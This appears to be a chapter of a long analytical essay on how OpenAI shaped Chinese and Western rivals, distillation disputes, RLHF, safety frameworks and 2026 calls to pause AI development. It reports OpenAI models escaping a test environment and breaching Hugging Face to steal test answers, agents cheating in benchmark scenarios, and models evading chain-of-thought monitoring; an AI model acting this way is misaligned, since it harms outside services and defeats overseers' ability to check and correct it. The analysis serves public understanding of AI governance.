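Chinese interest in language models and AGI predated GPT-3. Baidu released its first ERNIE model in March 2019, according to EqualOcean's *12 Leading Chinese Companies in the AI Large Model Sector*, 14 months before GPT-3 and a few months after Google's BERT, which ERNIE followed. BAAI dates from November 2018, and Zhang says Zhipu has aimed at AGI since its founding in 2019. GPT-3 changed which method these labs pursued. Without it, they would probably have followed Google's models and taken longer to build models of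 the same size.

### What ChatGPT changed in China

Chinese enthusiasm for language models seems to have cooled by 2022. Ding and Xiao list seven models from that year, down from 18, and four of the seven generated images or video. They also note that competition to build ever larger models eased after DeepMind's 2022 scaling study. Their list is not exhaustive, so the drop is only suggestive.

KrASIA's *China's Surge in AI Sees Large Language Models Take Center Stage* lists new start-ups "fueled by" ChatGPT as one of three main groups of Chinese developers, alongside internet platforms and computer-vision companies. The Chinese government approved the first eight language models for public release in August 2023, and the total later reached 117, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. MERICS blames heavy regulation for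 the late start. Alibaba invested billions of dollars in at least five of the leading start-ups and also built its own models.

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun, three of China's best-known laboratories, were all founded in 2023, within eight months of ChatGPT's launch. The hedge fund High-Flyer, which set up DeepSeek, had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before ChatGPT appeared, so it might have moved into general AI research anyway. Moonshot and StepFun depended on outside investors, so excitement about ChatGPT probably played a larger part in their founding.

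OpenAI also influenced the order in which Chinese developers built their models. Slides from Tsinghua University pair Chinese models with OpenAI's: ChatGLM with ChatGPT, CogView with the image generator DALL·E, CodeGeeX with the programming model Codex, and WebGLM with WebGPT. Opposite OpenAI's image-reading GPT-4V, the slides list a model that was still "on the way". A developer that follows another's list saves the effort of exploring ideas that fail, but finds it hard to get ahead.

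### The dispute over distillation

Besides copying OpenAI's ideas, Chinese developers may have distilled its models, which means training a smaller "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher". Distillation is common and not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competitors.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling US rivals' models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core" of the companies' strategy and had made development much faster and cheaper, as The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) reported.

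SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes allegations that six Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They allegedly opened large numbers of accounts, some of them fraudulent, and bought access through resellers. DeepSeek was accused of asking models to write out their reasoning step by step, which teaches a model trained on the responses how to solve problems as well as what the answers are. MiniMax was accused of switching its efforts to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. According to SecureWorld's summary, all six companies had drawn on Claude, and five had also drawn on OpenAI's models.

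American companies had made similar complaints in February. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude from more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it traced to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

China's ministries answered the agencies the next day. The Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and said American companies had distilled Chinese models extensively, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of protecting a monopoly and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Foreign Ministry spokesperson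 Mao Ning credited China's progress to its own scientific strength and its openness to cooperation, according to her ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026).

Parts of the American case are uncertain. SecureWorld notes that the agencies inferred that the Chinese government probably knew, but presented no direct evidence that it directed anything. The agencies also linked DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, but apart from some versions of GPT-4, every American model they listed for DeepSeek came out later. DeepSeek kept updating V3 and R1, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but the list cannot explain the original success of either model.

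The accusation against Moonshot has a similar problem. The agencies said Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5 could have affected only the last weeks of training. China's Ministry of Commerce had argued in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that such short gaps between American and Chinese releases count against the accusation. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a developer can train most of a model itself and still use a competitor's answers to finish it.

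Better evidence that the practice is widespread comes from Chinese researchers themselves. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and using those to train an Alibaba model further. They warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

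People still dispute how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Chinese developers had built models of GPT-3's size years before the alleged campaigns, so they had skills of their own. But a chip shortage had held them back since at least 2021, and distillation is especially useful to developers short of chips because they can query an expensive model once and reuse the answer many times.

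Distillation requires access to the answers of the model being copied, which makes public release more important than invention. While Google kept its best chatbots in the laboratory, Chinese developers could not distill them. By launching ChatGPT and pushing Google to release its own models, OpenAI gave followers models to copy. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, which makes the critics' complaint about Anthropic more serious.

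### Which rivals would exist without OpenAI

These are rough guesses about each rival, first without OpenAI and then without the 2022 launch of ChatGPT:

| Rival | If OpenAI had never existed | If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably not, though some of its founders might have built large models at Google | Yes, but with less money and less hurry |
| xAI | Musk would probably have backed some other competitor to Google | Later, if at all |
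| Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines | No, or in a very different form | Perhaps, but much smaller |
| Meta's Llama | Yes, probably a year or more later | Yes, mainly for researchers at first |
| Mistral | Perhaps, some years later | Perhaps, with much less money |
| Alibaba, Baidu and Z.AI | Yes, following Google's models | Yes, with fewer products for the public |
| DeepSeek | Perhaps, as a hedge fund's research project | Perhaps, somewhat later |
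| Moonshot and StepFun | Probably not by 2023 | Probably not by 2023 |

The case for OpenAI's influence is strongest for Anthropic, because its founders built GPT-3 and worked out the scaling laws together at OpenAI. They would have done notable work elsewhere, but they would have been scattered across several employers, and each would have had to persuade a company like Google to devote half its computing power to one model.

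The argument that OpenAI caused rival laboratories to spread is weakest on the supply of people who could start one, because Google had trained so many of them. Most of xAI's first 12 staff had worked at Google or DeepMind, as had Mensch and the founders of Character.AI. Some of them would have left even without OpenAI, because Google was slow to turn their ideas into products. But without ChatGPT they would have found it harder to raise money, so there would probably have been fewer and smaller new laboratories by 2023.

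## OpenAI's safety practices and whether rivals adopted them

The people who left OpenAI to start other laboratories took its ideas about safety with them, along with its methods for building large models. OpenAI's defenders count this in its favour. They argue that if a race was coming anyway, it helped to have a competitor that tested its models and published their risks, because others would copy it. This argument holds only if OpenAI started or spread those practices and its rivals kept to them when they became expensive.

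### Staged release, system cards and safety frameworks

OpenAI's first well-known precaution was the staged release of GPT-2. In February 2019 it published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full model in August. The staged release gave outsiders nine months to study the smaller versions, but a model of the full size was public after about six.

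Few developers copied GPT-2's step-by-step release schedule. Google kept its best chatbots private, and Meta made researchers apply for its large models. OpenAI itself switched to a paid online service for GPT-3, which let it cut off customers who misused the model. The closest parallel came seven years later, from Anthropic. Its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks. In June 2026, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public.

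The Decoder reports that OpenAI now calls its handling of GPT-2 an example of "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AGI to arrive as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees and says the gradual release was already iterative deployment. Brundage seems right, since OpenAI released each version after seeing how people used the one before.

Rivals imitated the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic and Google now publish similar documents with their major models. Google researchers, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, had earlier proposed "model cards", short documents that state what a model is for and where it fails. OpenAI's version was much longer and drew on tests by more than 50 outside experts. It described GPT-4's risks, but OpenAI kept the model's size, design and training method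 secret and gave competition as one of its reasons.

OpenAI followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI released a draft of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its own framework in May 2024. Eleven companies have now followed Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI.

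Anthropic (2026) takes credit for prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt the idea. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this, but OpenAI doesn't claim the idea as its own either. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* credits a proposal "first introduced by METR", an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, as had Anthropic's founders. OpenAI therefore deserves some indirect credit, though less than if it had adopted the idea while they worked there.

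The frameworks' influence on regulation may last. Williams and Freund note that the frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Those rules require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a company can no longer simply stop publishing this.

The Frontier Model Forum is harder to credit to any one company, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it together in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It funds research on testing and helps its members share information about threats. Members don't have to delay models, which probably made it easy to join.

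### RLHF, a safety method that helped sell chatbots

RLHF spread further than any of these practices, and it is the hardest to judge. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed its modern form together in 2017, when they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. With a language model, the method has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
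2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices. The predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer it 73 percent of the time, and if it scores three points more, 95 percent.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

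Paul Christiano, who led some of this work at OpenAI, had a safety motive. He thought having people judge an AI's actions was the simplest plausible way to make it do what people want. He expected this to fail eventually, but thought researchers could not productively study how it would fail until someone had a basic version working. Most machine learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought these judgements were too expensive to be a practical way to train AI. A first attempt with a language model in 2017 looked unpromising, and OpenAI finished its first full project of this kind in 2019.

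RLHF then helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT. It makes a model less likely to produce abuse or dangerous instructions and much better at doing what customers ask. Anthropic, Google and Meta all adopted it or a variant. They would have wanted it even if they cared nothing about safety, so its spread is poor evidence that OpenAI made them more careful.

In his January 2023 essay on RLHF, Christiano defended the research against the charge that it had sped up AI. His main critic in the discussion that followed argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation and made it easy to try, and that people had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. He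 believed that ordinary training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

They also estimated the size of the acceleration. Christiano guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the critic expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does. If RLHF deserves half the credit, it accounts for four to eight weeks of the critic's estimate, compared with the few days that Christiano attributed to all his own work at OpenAI.

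Much of the gap comes from disagreement over how much money was already going into AI. The critic guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Another participant doubted that the big technology companies could usefully spend more than about $50 billion that year. If the real total was closer to that, $10 billion was a 20 percent increase, and Christiano's conversion would give eight to ten weeks. The $10 billion figure looks reasonable in hindsight, because private investment in generative AI alone rose by about $25 billion in 2023, though ChatGPT caused only part of the rise.

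Christiano was also confident that others would eventually have developed RLHF for chatbots. The critic replied that only Anthropic, whose staff had come from OpenAI, also had a working version. That was wrong, because DeepMind had used RLHF to train its Sparrow chatbot before ChatGPT came out. But Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger effort to apply the method to language models, was a senior researcher on Sparrow, so all three laboratories had people from the same small team. DeepMind had helped to invent the method and would probably have applied it to chatbots without him, perhaps a year or two later.

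In February 2023, the two sides argued about Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, though nobody in the exchange could say how Microsoft had trained it. The critic relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and took Bing's outbursts as a sign that no company could sell a chatbot without it. Another participant answered that Microsoft had just trained the model badly, since an early version of Google's LaMDA also lacked RLHF but didn't repeat itself the way Bing did.

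Christiano made two concessions that matter more than the estimates. He had hoped RLHF would lead quickly to more ambitious safety methods, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. But those methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on other things. He also thought the strongest criticism of people like him was that they had helped train large language models at all. That criticism applies more to GPT-3, which Dario Amodei pushed for on safety grounds, than to RLHF.

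### The argument for releasing models early

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out why the company thought releasing models step by step was the careful thing to do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can plan for AGI in a vacuum, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong.
2. If developers release a series of gradually stronger models, they can learn from mistakes while the stakes are low. They avoid having only "one shot to get it right".
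3. A gradual transition gives the public and governments time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it.
4. The best safety research uses the most capable models, so a company that wants to do such research has to build them.
5. It is safer to reach AGI soon, because progress beyond it is then likely to be slower.

Some evidence supports the third step. Within a year of ChatGPT's launch, Britain had hosted the first global summit on AI safety, and Britain and the United States had both announced institutes to test advanced models. It seems unlikely that governments would have done this in 2023 because of a chatbot they had only read about. But warning helps less if nobody acts on it, and Anthropic wrote in 2026 that government action on AI safety had moved slowly over the previous three years.

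The fifth and least obvious step rests on the fear that a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power, could make progress jump suddenly. Chips get cheaper every year, whether or not anyone knows how to build AGI. If a working method for AGI appeared ten years later than it otherwise would have, and chips' performance per dollar kept rising by 49 percent a year, the same money would buy about 54 times as much computing power (1.49¹⁰). The developer could then make its system 54 times larger as fast as it could collect the chips, an increase that would take almost three years at the usual growth of about fourfold a year.

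Similarly, Christiano would prefer the first AI able to transform the world to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily has less room to speed up.

Critics reply that an early release also attracts money and chips, which use up the time it was supposed to gain. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, partly because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A year after OpenAI published its argument, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips, which Fortune (2024) calculated was about 13 times global sales of all chips in 2023. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* pointed out that more chips would increase the overhang he had said he was worried about. Altman never raised anything like that sum at once, but OpenAI's computing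 power still grew about 2.2-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate. At that rate, it would be 54 times as large in about five years.

Chips already in use can still be part of an overhang unless they are training the largest models, and most are not. Companies use many chips to answer customers' questions, and they could switch some of those to training within weeks if a much better training method appeared. The size of an overhang therefore depends on how much more computing power a developer could call on than its largest model is using, and selling chatbots, as OpenAI does, probably increases that.

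The overhang argument was also stronger in 2020 than in 2023. Epoch AI's data suggest that language models had caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds by mid-2020. If so, GPT-3 helped use up the overhang, and little of it was left when ChatGPT came out. And now that OpenAI expects AGI to come gradually, it has less reason to fear a sudden jump or to hurry to avoid one.

In the same document, OpenAI promised to "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the harms came to outweigh the benefits, and it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms. By then Google had declared its code red, promised to release Bard within weeks and begun to shorten its reviews. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after publishing the document. It may reasonably have thought that models this weak could not make a race unsafe. But OpenAI never said what evidence of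 an unsafe race would change its plans, so outsiders can't tell whether the promise had any effect.

### The Superalignment pledge and shorter tests

OpenAI made its largest safety pledge in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured.

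Less than a year later, in May 2024, both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received the share it was promised. Leike had a grievance, but his account is more credible because he gave up a senior job to say this in public.

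The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured in 2023 and none it acquired later. If OpenAI's computing power kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be about 23 times as large after four years, and the pledged amount would be less than 1 percent of it. No rival seems to have made a comparable promise, though Anthropic hired Leike to do similar work within weeks of his leaving OpenAI.

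The Decoder noted reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had also significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported that testers had six months with GPT-4, while some now got only days with new models. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI explained that it now improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that month, described a growing set of automated tests, with experts still doing "deep dives". Automated tests are faster, and a small update needs less checking than a new model. But automated tests mainly find what their designers thought to look for, and a tester who takes two months to discover an ability is usually looking for something nobody expected.

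### How safety promises came to depend on rivals

The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework included a new clause. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It set itself four conditions:

- It would first confirm that the risks had really changed.
- It would say publicly that it was making an adjustment.
- It would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
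- It would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who criticized the clause (Fortune, 2025). The same update removed persuasion, meaning AI's ability to manipulate people, from the framework and left it to OpenAI's rules for using its products.

The conditions are better than nothing, because OpenAI has at least promised to announce any adjustment. When Google lowered its standards for launching Bard, the public learned of it from leaks. But the clause makes the least careful serious competitor the reference point for everyone else. Suppose that competitor's safeguards score 40 out of 100 and OpenAI's score 90. OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective. It could also fairly easily conclude that this added little risk, because a more dangerous model would already be on the market. A third company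 with a similar clause could then do the same.

Anthropic had this kind of exception before OpenAI did. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was close to causing a catastrophe. In October 2024, six months before OpenAI's clause, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic put this in a footnote, and many readers believed that its promise to pause was unconditional.

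Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped its commitment to stop developing and releasing models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The new version kept the existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons but turned most of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models.

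Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak grounds for urging others to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. And one company could not meet the hardest requirements alone, such as protecting its models from the most capable state hackers. Williams and Freund add a reason from the policy itself, that pausing would have let less responsible developers take the lead. They also point out that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

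Competition, from OpenAI among others, was therefore only part of the cause. But Anthropic's new policy follows the logic of a race quite closely. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could loosen them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, too, the leader can take more precautions only when it is further ahead.

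Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to retain a promise it would not follow. But they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

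A month later, OpenAI did pause. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. On 7 August it decided that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and says its largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

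The pause is the best evidence that a safety framework can change what a company does. OpenAI also gave up computing power, estimating that its new monitoring needs about 20 percent as much as the work it monitors. But OpenAI acted after its models had already attacked other companies, and it admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The pause also lasted only two weeks, which a company could spare even in a close race, because laboratories are months apart.

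### OpenAI compared with its rivals in 2026

Three comparisons from 2026 measure different aspects of AI safety. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade companies on 37 indicators, from dangerous-capability tests to protection for whistleblowers. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). In December the security company Gray Swan began tracking how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, cheat in 25 test scenarios.

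| Comparison | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, overall grade (July) | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) |
| FAR.AI, result of attacks on safeguards (July) | Held | Held | Broke for under $300 | Broke for under $300 |
| Gray Swan, share of runs with cheating (December) | 0.8% | 4.1% | 8.0% | 50.9% |

OpenAI comes first or joint first in the two tests of models, and second in the grades for company practice. Anthropic is ahead in five of the six areas graded, while OpenAI leads in the sixth, risk assessment, because it runs more kinds of tests and works with more outside testers. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the staff group that advises on safety, and to assess the dangers of using a model internally before staff use it widely rather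 than afterwards.

None of the three fully measures how careful a company is. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack or the pause. It also campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades rely heavily on what companies publish or report about themselves. Gray Swan's figure for Google is for Gemini 4 Neon. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, so results can vary widely between models from the same company. OpenAI's low rate came only months after its agents had attacked real companies.

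Even so, it is hard to call OpenAI the careless competitor among today's frontier laboratories, because on these tests it is about as careful as Anthropic and somewhat more careful than Google. But the results are little evidence of whether Google would have been more careful without OpenAI, because Google lowered its standards in 2023 in response to ChatGPT.

Newer companies had the worst results. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all founded in 2023 in the months after ChatGPT's launch. Their average score was 0.48, against 2.32 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that models anyone can download did worst in the December tracker, and DeepSeek and Mistral are known for releasing such models. Having had less time to build safety teams is a poor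 excuse, because Anthropic was only two years old when it published the first safety framework. If ChatGPT helped to bring these three companies into the field, the critics' case on safety rests more on them than on how OpenAI tests its own models.

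## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and the 2026 calls to slow down

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was worried that a race in the last stage of AGI development would leave no time for safety. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

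To keep this stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI would have to give up just when the prize was closest. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the charter's next principle, in which OpenAI wrote that it had to be on the "cutting edge" of AI because advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough. To honour both, OpenAI would have to develop AI as fast as it could and then stop if someone else moved faster. As late as February 2023, OpenAI cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

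### Whether anyone has met the conditions

Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and by June 2026 it was releasing models that no competitor could match.

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" in the charter. If it means wanting AGI to benefit everyone, Anthropic qualifies, and so would most laboratories. Whether Anthropic is "safety-conscious" is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded it slightly above OpenAI, so it qualifies if the term means at least as careful as OpenAI. But OpenAI would stop competing with this project, so the standard should be higher. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade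 above 10 percent. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

A project can pass the test of being close to AGI with only a 3 percent chance of success each month, because that gives it a 52 percent chance over two years (1 − 0.97²⁴). Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman as saying that AGI will "probably get developed during this president's term". That term ends in January 2029, so his forecast implies that from January 2027 some developer will probably be within two years of AGI. OpenAI also hopes to have an automated AI researcher, able to set its own research questions, by March 2028. It could hardly expect to achieve that and also think that Anthropic was nowhere near AGI.

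The remaining condition is that the other project gets there before OpenAI does. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". He believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If he is right, OpenAI got there first and the clause no longer applies. But the charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Kahn reported OpenAI's own figures from that month, which count against Brockman's view. More than half of the successful research tasks that took its agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once.

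I think Anthropic came close to meeting the clause's conditions in the summer of 2026, when it was ahead, but the case for that weakened once Astra came out. This shows a flaw in the clause, which works when one careful project is clearly ahead but doesn't require either project to yield when two are level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are the most dangerous.

The clause also has no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether Anthropic was careful enough and close enough to building AGI. Anthropic would then have to agree to the terms, which is hard to imagine given Altman and Amodei's history. Something similar was proposed in November 2023, when the board that had just fired Altman approached Amodei about replacing him and merging the two companies, but Amodei declined, according to Reuters.

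In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without its promise to stop competing, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. The charter stayed on OpenAI's website, which leaves the clause's status unclear. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. This argument has some force, since stopping to help one leading project would concentrate AGI in a single organisation, which the founders wanted to prevent in 2015. But OpenAI knew that when it wrote the clause, and it dropped the promise just as it came to have more to lose by keeping it.

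### What OpenAI's leaders asked for instead

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, Axios reported. The following week Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work fell behind, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

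On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models, including an unreleased research system, had breached Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said on Capitol Hill that pacing AI as models become more capable was "in everyone's interest".

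The petition "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after the disclosure. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list from that day, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Pachocki signed, as did many people who had left OpenAI to build its competitors, including Amodei, Jared Kaplan, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever.

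Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the petition asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down later, but does not ask any company to slow down now. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. A company can endorse the petition without changing much about its work, but some individual signatories went much further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Alex Zhao used the Manhattan Project, once Altman's model for OpenAI, as a warning about what governments will risk when they fear falling behind.

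On 6 September, three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) published the essay *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards.

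His reasons were that OpenAI's main way of checking a model was becoming less reliable. The company had relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, without training the model on what that reasoning contained. But models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing anything down. OpenAI had found Astra harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Altman shared the essay and called it an important post, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

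In the same essay, Pachocki explained why OpenAI was working towards AI that improves itself. He did not think researchers should collectively speed up, but he saw doing so as the only way to stay at the frontier. He gave almost the same reason for OpenAI's decision, around 2017, to seek far more computing power than it had planned. He also recalled that on the night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague first saw that reasoning models would scale, they sat in the office wondering how to alert people to what was coming.

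Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that in November Pachocki went beyond expressing hopes and proposed limits on development, with perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity is the mathematical constant e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

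A perplexity limit is easier to write into an agreement than a word like "dangerous", provided that everyone measures perplexity on the same text. But much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards models for solving problems and does not aim to lower perplexity. I think a limit on perplexity alone could still allow progress by that method.

### What was actually delayed

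The record of delays in 2026 is short, and OpenAI was not responsible for all of it:

| What was held up | Who held it up | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models meant for release | OpenAI | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Astra's release | OpenAI | Probably less than four weeks |
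| Full release of GPT-5.6 | US officials | Not disclosed |
| Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US officials | Several weeks |
| Early training of a recent Anthropic model | Anthropic | Not disclosed |

OpenAI gave the length of its training pause but not the dates. Altman was already describing a pause in late July, so at least part of it began before 7 August, when the company decided that Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. Right after the breach, OpenAI also stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored these abilities in stages. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting for more secure systems.

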